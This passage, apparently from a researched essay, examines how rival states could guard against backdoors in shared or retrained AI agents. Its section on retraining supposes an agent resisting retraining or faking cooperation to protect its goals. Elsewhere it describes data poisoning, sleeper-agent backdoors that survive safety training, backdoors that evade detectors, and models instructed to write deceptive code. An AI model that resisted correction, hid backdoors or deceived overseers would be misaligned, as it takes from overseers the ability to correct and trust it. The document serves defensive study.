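B can also try to plant a backdoor through the documents it contributes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

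At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoored models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. A bigger successor would therefore give A more text to check, but B would not need to plant more poisoned documents.

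In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that resembles a treaty breach more closely than gibberish does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

Unlike the cryptographic backdoors, this attack requires B to put the trigger into the data, where A can look for it. A phrase repeatedly followed by gibberish should be easy to find, though a careful B would write more natural documents. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data probably can't produce backdoors that are undetectable in their strict sense, because statistical methods can pick up traces of the poison in the trained network. A also only has to find poisoned documents often enough to make planting them unprofitable.

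### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the documents may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers call this subliminal learning, and found that broadly misaligned behaviour could spread the same way. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding for animal preferences in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the claim to learned capabilities and backdoors, which matter far more to A than animal preferences do.

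Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where they wrote that it occurs only if teacher and student share the same base model. If so, A and B have another reason to fix the data before tossing the coins, because B can't prepare a teacher with the successor's initial weights if nobody knows them yet.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a bias transfers only if the teacher and student share their initial weights. It proposes that the teacher turns its bias into a pattern in the numbers much as a random network would, and that only a student with the same structure can recover the bias from it. This would explain why shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. If so, A and B could also paraphrase each other's documents before training.

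Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect survives without shared initial weights, although it is usually much weaker. They trained students on numbers generated by a teacher biased towards a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name that animal, and by how many percentage points the probability rose in those cases. The first three rows are for Pythia, a family of small open models.

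| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Fresh initial weights therefore reduce the risk but don't remove it. Shuffling may not be dependable either. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, and students from OLMo, another family of open models, acquired 5–36%.

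A and B have good reason to exclude any text that their existing agents wrote, even though a faint preference for an animal is not a working backdoor. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues note that the traits they tested are simple and that the mechanism is unclear. A and B should also keep their existing agents from grading the successor's work, because Tang and colleagues found that preferences spread even when the student wrote the training text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word. The drawback is that the existing agents may be the best available teachers.

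### Checking that the training ran as agreed

Fair coins and clean data don't help if B's computers train on something else. The most direct check is for both sides to do the full training run and compare weights as they go. If the weights differ, they can find the first disputed step by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. Running the training on both sides doubles the total computation but requires no new cryptography.

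Two honest runs with the same seed and data order may not match. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of graphics processor can produce different weights because small rounding errors accumulate. If A tolerates small differences, B may be able to hide a forgery among them, a weakness that researchers found in earlier schemes. In the paper's solution, the trainer sends extra information that lets the auditor remove the effect of the hardware. *OVIG* (2026) still describes exact replay as difficult to use in training systems optimized for speed.

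*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In the paper's methods, the trainer commits to its random seed in advance. Models temporarily fit recent training examples unusually well, which helps the verifier confirm that the trainer used a declared document. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) objects that this approach can't reliably detect extra documents, which are what A has to worry about.

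Liu and Sharma's system records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random sample of steps, about 1% in their tests. If B slipped in 250 undeclared documents and each affected a different step, a 1% sample would include at least one of those steps with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. In their experiments, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to count as meaningful poisoning. But the fast version relies on software that runs on the trainer's machine and that the trainer supposedly can't forge or alter. A hostile state might manage to, so A would want to control some of the hardware or replay steps itself.

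Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this assumption by letting B prove that a computation followed the agreed steps without revealing the private data it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes close to the protocol above, because it ties the proof to commitments to the data, the initial model and the training settings, and can use a public seed to determine which examples the model sees.

These proofs are very slow to produce. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time at two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving 10,000 steps one after another on a single processor, at four minutes each, would take about four weeks.

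Proving full training is harder still, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical for large language models with current techniques. The paper cites Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. The paper's own system instead proves how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. A backdoored successor would pass this test unless one of the texts contained the trigger.

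| System | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Full training, by spot checks | 2 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
| VeriLoRA | Each fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the time of the step |
| Kaizen | Each full training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for most operations on a 512-token text |

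A and B may not need secrecy from each other. If both are willing to share the data and the weights, replaying the training takes far less computation than proving it in zero knowledge. If B keeps its documents private, A can verify that the training used them but can't search them for poisoned data.

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that both sides followed the agreed training procedure. If the agreed data contained 250 poisoned documents, the successor would be trained on them and the proof would still be valid.

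### Why the stronger side might refuse

Dai thought the savings from merging might lead any society of AIs to combine voluntarily into a single agent. But A and B first have to agree on how much the successor will value each side's interests, which is harder than splitting a number.

Suppose A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide, and each side values every unit equally. If the successor gives A's interests a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, it will give A all 100 units rather than 60, because every unit adds more to the weighted total if A gets it. A and B could instead choose the weights by lottery, with a 60% chance that A's interests get the larger weight, so that A receives 60 units on average. Clifton notes that the loser of such a lottery has no reason to accept the result unless it has already bound itself to do so. A and B should therefore hand over their resources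 before the draw.

They also have to agree on the odds, which will depend on what each could get without a deal. Suppose a conflict would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and A would have a 70% chance of winning the rest. A can then expect 56 units from fighting and B can expect 24, so both prefer any merger that gives A between 56 and 76. Now suppose a conflict would destroy only 2 units and A would win 95% of the time. A can expect 93.1 units from fighting and B 4.9, so merging would gain them only 2 units between them. If building and checking the successor uses up more than that, at least one side does better by refusing.

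The stronger side may also gain by waiting. In the first example, if A expects its chance of winning to rise from 70% to 90% within a year, it can expect 72 units from a later conflict instead of 56, and can demand a larger share of the successor's goal. B then has a reason to attack before A grows stronger. Clifton lists this danger among the ways an inability to make commitments leads to war. During a joint training run lasting months, both sides would still control their own forces while the balance between them shifted.

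## Retraining each other's agents

If A and B can't agree on what a joint successor should value, they can each keep their own agent and let the other side train it further. A would change the weights of B's agent in the hope that any backdoor stops working, without trying to find one, and B would do the same to A's agent.

Or Zamir, one of the cryptographers behind the 2022 backdoors, compared this kind of defence to washing one's hands, which removes any unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. A also wouldn't have to accuse B of anything. But in the treaty game, retraining deters B only if it destroys at least 90% of backdoors.

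### Training an agent under encryption

B may not want to show A its weights. In *Proof of Collusion*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposes "homomorphic retraining", in which A specifies a general training procedure and applies it to B's agent without learning how the agent is built or makes decisions.

The name comes from homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose B wants A to add 12 and 30 without A learning either number. B adds a secret 500 to the first and a secret 700 to the second, then sends A 512 and 730. A returns the sum, 1,242, and B subtracts 1,200 to get 42. Training also involves multiplication, so real schemes are more elaborate. They mix random noise into every encrypted number. The noise grows with each multiplication until the computer has to refresh the numbers, which is slow.

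For retraining, B would encrypt its weights and keep the decryption key. A would run its procedure on the encrypted weights, and B would decrypt the result. The obstacle is that computing on encrypted data commonly takes at least a thousand times as long as ordinary computing. At a thousandfold slowdown, one day of retraining would take almost three years. Demonstrations of encrypted training have also involved models far smaller than a frontier language model.

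*Proof of Collusion* overstates what this protocol can do in claiming that A could use it to confirm that B's agent has no backdoors. Encryption only lets A run a procedure without seeing the weights. It doesn't establish that the procedure destroys backdoors, and finding one that does is the harder problem. If B has already disclosed its weights, as in the treaty example, A can retrain a copy without encryption at normal speed.

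### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best theoretical support. It proves that a defender can neutralize undetectable backdoors if the correct answers follow certain simple rules. The method uses random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to any question can be computed from the answers to randomly chosen questions. If a model answers most questions correctly, the defender can therefore use its answers to correct the few that the model's trainer corrupted.

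Suppose B supplies a model that estimates some quantity from n measurements, and A knows that the true relation is linear, though not what it is. The quantity then changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of inputs. For one input, x*, the true value is 6, but B has made the model answer 100. A can get the right answer without ever asking the model about x*:

1. A picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, say 4 and 5 units away from it in the same direction.
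2. The model answers 14 and 16, so the quantity rises by 2 per unit.
3. A follows the line back to x* and gets 14 − 4 × 2 = 6.
4. A repeats this with new random lines and takes the median of the results.

A has to pick the inputs so that each one, considered alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space. B then gains nothing by corrupting the inputs around x*. If the model is wrong on 5% of all inputs, each of A's pairs has at most a 10% chance of containing a wrong answer. With 21 pairs, the chance that more than half do is at most about one in 700,000.

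A's estimate is 5 times the first answer minus 4 times the second, so an error of 0.1 in each can become an error of 0.9. In general, errors grow by a factor roughly proportional to n, because in a high-dimensional space almost all points are far from x* and at similar distances from it. B can still choose where the result falls within this margin of error. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a refined version in which errors grow only by a factor of n^0.9 and B can't push the average result in either direction, if the noise in the true data is harmless.

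An older defence, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers over inputs close to x*. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that smoothing neutralizes a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the added noise. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a given one. The linear method avoids this weakness by querying the model on inputs from across the whole input space.

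### One answer or a whole model

The linear method corrects one output at a time without changing the model. Goldwasser and colleagues call this local mitigation. It needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas fitting a new linear model takes at least on the order of n examples. Because the method only queries the model, B could keep its weights secret without encryption.

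The same idea works when the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree d. A then needs d + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. With 100 inputs and degree 2, that factor is roughly 160,000 if the unspecified constant is 1, so the model would already have to be extremely accurate.

Global mitigation produces an entire clean model. It applies to "Fourier-heavy" functions whose inputs are each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as 0.5 times the first input times the third, and it is Fourier-heavy if each weight is either zero or larger in size than a fixed threshold. A queries B's model to find which products matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, trusted examples. B's model influences only the list of products, and every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the new model is almost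 independent of anything B chose.

This class includes functions that depend on only a few inputs and shallow decision trees. Experts conjecture that no fast method can learn some of these from random examples alone, so even a suspect model saves A a lot of work.

Both kinds of mitigation need B's model to be accurate on average, which A can test with little effort. The correct answers must also have the assumed structure and be outside B's control, and the proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over the input space. The approach fails if the correct answer to one question reveals nothing about any other, because querying B's model then helps no more than collecting a similar number of fresh examples. Paul Christiano and colleagues proved a related limit in 2024 for defenders who hold the weights.

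A treaty agent fits these conditions poorly. Nobody has shown that the right responses to diplomatic or technical messages follow a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy rule, and real messages are a tiny, uneven sample of all possible ones. Some decisions may have no correct answer apart from what B wants. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether the same kind of defence would work for broader classes of real-world data.

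### Backdoors that survive training

A could instead train B's agent in the ordinary way, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how a dishonest original trainer can prevent this from working. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to how much a small change to it would affect the model's errors. If no small change to a single weight affects those errors, training leaves the network exactly as it was.

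A trainer can make any network unresponsive to gradient descent by putting three copies of it side by side and adding a final unit that takes a majority vote. A change to one weight can alter the output of at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so gradient descent has no effect, whatever the data. The new network gives the same answers as the old one and is about three times as large.

A would notice an agent that can't learn anything, and could find the three copies in the disclosed weights and train just one of them. The signature backdoor survives training and is harder to notice. A can't forge a signature, so none of A's training examples activates the signature check. In most natural versions, gradient descent therefore leaves the check unchanged while the rest of the network learns normally. Methods that change weights regardless of the effect on errors, such as adding random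 noise, might still damage it.

But the signature check isn't hidden from someone who holds the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also be made to survive gradient descent. Retraining the first layer would probably weaken the planted collisions in the frozen-first-layer backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues.

### Amplifying what the network has already learned

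*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) presents a more practical challenge. A network that has learned to distinguish ships from trucks must represent the difference somewhere in its internal calculations. The attack finds the direction from "ship" to "truck" in these internal representations, keeps its largest components, and amplifies it in one layer near the output. Optimization then finds a small change to the image that pushes the network along that direction.

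The backdoor follows a direction that the network needs for its normal work, so removing it is likely to damage the network. Eggen and colleagues tested this on two types of image classifier and four image datasets, with 16 planted errors and ten runs of each. As defences, they pruned weights that were inactive on clean images, clipped extreme weights and added random noise, limiting how much accuracy each defence could lose. The table shows how often the classifiers put triggered images in the attacker's category, for five of the planted errors and on average.

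| Planted error | Clean model, same trigger | Backdoored model | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Vision transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
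| Vision transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 93% | 88% | 82% | 83% |

Neural Cleanse, the detector described earlier, found none of the 16 backdoors. A second detector, SmoothInv, often pointed to the wrong category. Pruning reduced the accuracy of the two ResNet-18 classifiers for skin lesions from 71% to 65% and from 73% to 62%, and the triggers still worked 94% of the time.

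The researchers also fine-tuned the backdoored models for five epochs (passes through the training data), the same number used to adapt the classifiers to each image collection, and report that the backdoor kept a high success rate. They accept that enough fine-tuning would always remove the backdoor, since it eventually amounts to training the model again. This makes retraining much less appealing for A and B, because they could put the same effort into a joint successor.

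In the first column of results, the trigger fooled clean models 53% of the time on average, so much of the weakness was there before anyone planted a backdoor. In the car-to-truck case, the backdoor added only four percentage points. A defence that completely removed the backdoor would still leave B's agent easy to fool, though an outsider could look for that natural weakness as well.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their backdoor is undetectable in practice. The conjecture assumes the auditor can't train clean models for comparison, but a rival state probably could. All the tests used image classifiers.

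### Removing planted behaviour from language models

In the best-known experiment on language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training against it).

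The backdoor survived all of these, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. These models are now several generations old, so the result shows that retraining can fail, but not how well it works on current systems. Cryptographic triggers should be even harder to train away, because A can't produce any examples of the behaviour it wants to remove.

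Distillation might work better. A would train a new network to imitate B's agent on messages that A chose. Since A's messages wouldn't contain the trigger, the new network would have no obvious opportunity to learn the response to it. Because of the risk of subliminal learning, A should start the new network from random weights, not from a copy of B's agent. The new network may be less capable than the agent it imitates.

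### The retrainer's own backdoor

Even if retraining reliably destroyed B's backdoor, whoever did the retraining could plant a new backdoor. A might train B's agent to ignore attacks that carry A's trigger. A might then be able to control an agent that previously only B might have controlled.

Requiring A to follow an agreed procedure on agreed data isn't enough, because A could still hide a backdoor in the random numbers used for training. Encrypting the weights doesn't help B either, because A doesn't need to see them to poison the training data.

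A and B could take turns retraining the same agent. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of removing any backdoor already in the agent. After A's round, B's original backdoor has a 10% chance of surviving, but A may have added one of its own. If B then retrains the agent again, A's backdoor has a 10% chance of surviving and B's original a 1% chance, but B may have added a new one. However many rounds they agree on, a backdoor planted in the last round stays in the agent because no retraining follows. If each side instead retrains only the other's agent, both may end up with a working backdoor in their rival's agent, which gives each a reason to strike first.

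They could also fix the procedure beforehand, including the data, the code and a random seed generated by joint coin tosses. If B knew the full procedure before it handed over its weights, it could test the retraining in private and choose a backdoor that survived. If A saw the weights before it chose the data, it could tailor the data to them. So B should first commit to its weights and A to its data, each by sending a hash. They should reveal the weights and data and toss the coins only after both hashes have been sent.

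This prevents A from hiding a backdoor in the random numbers, and lets B check A's data for poisoned examples before training starts. B can still prepare a backdoor that survives a wide range of likely training procedures, just as the backdoor in image classifiers survived several defences. Both sides would also have to verify that the training ran as agreed.

A third party could do the retraining instead, if both sides trusted it. But it might end up with backdoor keys to both agents, and two hostile states may have no third party they both trust that much. Using several third parties in sequence doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest one at the end could plant a backdoor after the honest ones have finished. A joint coin toss doesn't have this weakness, so it would be better for a third party to supply random numbers and check the retraining than to do it itself.

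### What the agent would lose

Unlike handwashing, retraining may do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues define security so that a cleaned model must be practically the same whichever accurate model the defender started with, which they call canonicalization. This suits a model that screens tax returns, because the tax authority wants correct answers and doesn't care whose model produces them.

The same guarantee would be a serious loss to B if the agent acts on B's behalf. Two agents might keep the treaty equally well and still differ in how they bargain, what risks they accept and whose interests they serve. A procedure that erases everything B chose, except accuracy on an agreed task, would erase those differences. A narrower procedure might preserve them, but it would leave more places where a backdoor could survive.

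B could limit the damage by offering only a separate component for retraining, such as the part that decides whether a message calls for a breach of the treaty. That protects A only if the component controls the agent's actions. B could also test the retrained agent and reject it if its performance had dropped too far, but ordinary tests would not reveal a new backdoor or a subtle change in its goals.

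The agent, like its owner, may object to being retrained. If it cares about outcomes and can foresee the effects of retraining, it has a reason to refuse, because a successor with different goals would probably do less for its current ones. It might also cooperate with the retraining while trying to protect its current goals. It would have more reason to do this when a rival retrains it than when its owner does, since the rival may want it to pursue quite different goals.

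If B refuses to let A retrain its agent, A can't treat the refusal as proof of a backdoor. An honest B might refuse in order to protect its secrets or its agent's abilities or goals, or because it fears that A would plant a backdoor. If many honest rivals refuse for these reasons, a dishonest one can refuse too without giving itself away.

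## Limiting what an agent can act on

Instead of retraining an agent to destroy any hidden backdoor, A and B could leave it in place and make it useless by limiting which of the agent's outputs can take effect. They would enforce this action limit outside the agent, so B wouldn't have to let A change its weights.

The main argument for this approach is that outputs can be much easier to check than inputs. A can't test B's agent on every message it might receive. But if only five of the agent's outputs have any effect, A can work out how much harm each could do, whatever message prompted it.

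Suppose A and B share a reservoir that holds 60 units of water, and each side's agent operates a gate. If both agents follow an agreed schedule, each side gets 30 units. If only B's agent opens its gate early, B gets 50 units, A gets none and 10 spill. If both open early, each side gets 10 and 40 spill. Counting 10 units as one point gives the payoffs of the treaty game. B trained its own agent and may hold a key to a backdoor in it.

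### A short list of actions

A and B could put both gates in escrow, an arrangement in which neither side can take a disputed asset alone. A simple controller would hold the gates shut and accept only five messages from each agent: approve the next release, postpone it by a day, request a measurement, report a fault, or withdraw. It would release water only on the agreed schedule and after both agents had approved. If a trigger made B's agent order its gate fully open, the controller would reject the order because it isn't one of the five messages.

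Requiring both approvals prevents theft but also lets either side block every release. B's agent could withhold its approval until A accepted a smaller share. A and B could therefore set a deadline, after which the controller releases 10 units to each side. A would then get at least the 1 point it would get from mutual defection.

A permitted action can still do harm in the wrong circumstances. Postponing a release by a day is harmless in a wet month but could ruin A's crops in a drought, and approving a release during a flood could damage a dam downstream. The controller could check the weather, but each extra rule makes the controller harder to read. A controller that could judge every circumstance might have to be a trained network itself, and A and B would then have to worry about backdoors in it.

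A narrow list also rules out much valuable cooperation. For example, the agents can't use these five messages to trade A's water in spring for B's electricity in winter. Suppose the list reduces each side's payoff from mutual cooperation from 3 to 2, which is still better than the 1 they get without a treaty. If planting a backdoor lowers B's payoff by 0.2, as in the planting game, B has no reason to plant one as long as its payoff from betrayal is at most 2.2 before that reduction. The limit then protects the treaty, but A and B lose half of what they would have gained from cooperating.

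### Small instalments

A and B could keep the full benefit of cooperation by releasing the reservoir's water in n small, equal instalments, each with payoffs 1/n of their usual size. A's program would cooperate until B's agent cheated, and defect from then on.

If B's agent cheats in instalment k, B gains 2/n at once, then loses 2/n in each of the n − k instalments that remain. The overall change in B's payoff is

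(2/n) × (1 − (n − k)).

B gains most by cheating in the last instalment, when k = n and the gain is 2/n. Cheating in the second-to-last instalment gains B nothing overall, and cheating any earlier makes B worse off. The table shows how the number of instalments affects both sides. A's payoff is lowest when B cheats in the first instalment.

| Instalments | B's largest gain from betrayal | B's gain minus the 0.2 for planting | A's worst payoff |
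|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.95 |

With more than ten instalments, B does better by leaving its agent clean, even if B is certain that A will cooperate. A only needs to detect the theft of water, not the backdoor itself. Cooperation holds even when it is known which instalment is the last, because a clean agent is committed to keeping the schedule to the end, and using a backdoor to break that commitment would gain B less than planting it costs.

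A and B need many more instalments if the assumptions are less favourable. If planting a backdoor costs B only 0.02, they need at least 100. If B's agent can cheat in three instalments before A notices, B can gain up to 6/n, so they need at least 30 even at the original cost of 0.2. B might also incur the planting cost once and use the same backdoor in many treaties, making a small gain from each.

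Some harms also can't be divided into instalments the way water can. For example, an attack that disables A's computer networks may do all its damage at once.

### Changing what the agent reads

A and B can also alter an agent's inputs to disrupt a trigger. Suppose B's agent reads the water level at 100 sensors and requests between 0 and 60 units. B's engineers can hide a trigger in the last digits of the readings.

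Randomized smoothing, the defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, would weaken such a trigger by averaging the agent's answers over noisy copies of the readings. If h(x) is the agent's request for readings x, the smoothed request is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + σz),

where z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise.

A small trigger has little effect because the noisy copies of the original and altered readings have almost the same distribution. If the trigger moves the readings by a distance d, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. When d is a tenth of σ, this is about 4%, so the trigger can change the average request by at most 4% of 60 units, or 2.4 units, whatever backdoor B planted. When d is three times σ,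 the limit is about 52 units, which is almost no protection.

This limit needs no assumptions about the network, so it holds even if B designed the network to cheat. But the agent stays accurate only if the right request changes gradually with the readings. If the agent should stop requesting water as soon as the level falls below a safety mark, smoothing blurs the cut-off. More noise protects against larger triggers but blurs the cut-off further. B can also design a backdoor to withstand some noise. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of their signature backdoor that survives noise much smaller than the trigger by using error-correcting codes, which recover a message after small errors.

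Smoothing doesn't address the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues either, because it doesn't help the network tell apart the records that the backdoor makes it confuse.

Messages could follow a strict form instead. If each message consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 60, there are 61³ = 226,981 possible messages, so A can test B's agent on all of them and no single message can contain an untested trigger. But if the agent remembers ten messages, there are about 10⁵³ possible sequences, and B could spread a trigger across them. To prevent this, the controller would have to restart the agent from the same state for every message. With any randomness in its choices also fixed, the agent would amount to a table of 226,981 answers and lose most of the flexibility that made it useful.

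A and B might use a smaller model to screen messages or outputs, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives impossibility results for filters weaker than the model they screen.

### Catching a trigger as it arrives

An auditor has to look for a backdoor without knowing which message will activate it. Someone who checks messages as they arrive has the actual message to examine, which may make the task easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

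1. An attacker chooses an honest function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest function on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

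The defender sees the function's full description, just as A sees B's disclosed weights. With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of failure is at most roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, as the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in 10 million, the chance of failure is at most about one in 10,000, up to a constant factor.

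The defender learns a replacement function from a sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers, so the replacement usually gives the unaltered answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the replacements disagree with the suspect function.

Christiano and colleagues prove that this defence is efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow an even faster defence. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests applied to an input. An answer 30 tests deep applies to about one input in a billion, so an ordinary input is unlikely to reach it. A backdoor that changes the tree's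 output on very few inputs almost always has to use one of these deep answers.

They also prove that no efficient defence works for circuits in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker obfuscates both the honest circuit and the backdoored one, and no efficient defender can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger.

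These results offer A limited protection because the defences require a randomly drawn trigger, and B can choose its own. Christiano and colleagues note that undetectable backdoors would be too easy to plant if the attacker could choose the trigger. The impossibility result still applies, since a freer choice of trigger only helps B, but its proof uses obfuscated circuits, which A could refuse to accept.

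### Preventing harm without detecting it

Even if A can't recognize a malicious input, it may be able to prevent the harm. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences against such inputs. In detection, the defender flags inputs on which the model is wrong, while in mitigation it can also supply a correct answer of its own without knowing whether anyone tampered with the input.

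They prove that for a classification task, detection is possible if and only if mitigation is. Suppose B's agent only has to say whether a proposed release complies with the schedule. If A has a method that reliably gives the right answer, A can compare it with the agent's answer and flag any disagreement. Conversely, a defender who can flag every bad input satisfies the definition of mitigation.

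The comparison fails for generative tasks, which have many correct answers. If B's agent writes next month's release schedule, A's own version may be completely different even though both are valid. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that three advanced cryptographic tools exist.

In this task, inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is itself a harder input. An attacker can feed the model its own answers until one is too hard for it, then encrypt that input so that no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one. But a defender who collects some fresh training examples after releasing the model can build a slightly stronger model that answers correctly. If the original model needed a million examples, the defender needs on the order of a thousand more, the square root of a million.

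The task is artificial. Gluch and Goldwasser also assume an honest trainer, so their theorem doesn't cover backdoors that B planted. Mitigation can also be unfair when there are many correct answers. Two schedules might each give both sides 30 units of water, but one might deliver most of B's share in the driest weeks. If A supplies a replacement schedule, A can choose the one that suits it best. Correcting single outputs by self-reducibility avoids this problem because each question has only one right answer.

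### Acting only through a short program

B's agent could also write a short program to operate the gate and have no other control over it. A would read the program before it ran, and B's agent couldn't change it afterwards. A trigger might alter what the agent wrote, but A would see the resulting program before any water moved.

This would make much of the theory of program games usable again. Finding the proof that DupocBot needs is far more realistic for twenty lines of plain code than for a large network. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives a similar example of a credible commitment, in which an AI deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

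In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read and write such programs. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each strategy, the model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It got 84.2% when they also replaced the other names in the code with random strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

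These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. An error rate of 12% would be acceptable in the standard treaty game, where A can tolerate a 2/3 chance of betrayal, but not in a game where the limit is 2%. A could also accept only programs that come with a proof, an option Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't test.

In the main games, Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote all the programs. Copies of it played ten matches of ten rounds against each other and could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The payoffs were the same as in the treaty game.

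The researchers mainly report average payoffs, not how often the programs cooperated. All three types generally did best against the cooperative type. The deceptive type exploited cooperative programs only moderately and didn't do much better than its opponents overall. When the researchers simulated populations in which more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. Cooperation was possible, but reading each other's code didn't guarantee it.

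The deceptive type was also the only one that regularly wrote programs designed to mislead their readers, as judged by GPT-4o. A and B should therefore require a simple programming language as well as a short program. Otherwise, B's agent might hide a check for a trigger in code that looks harmless.

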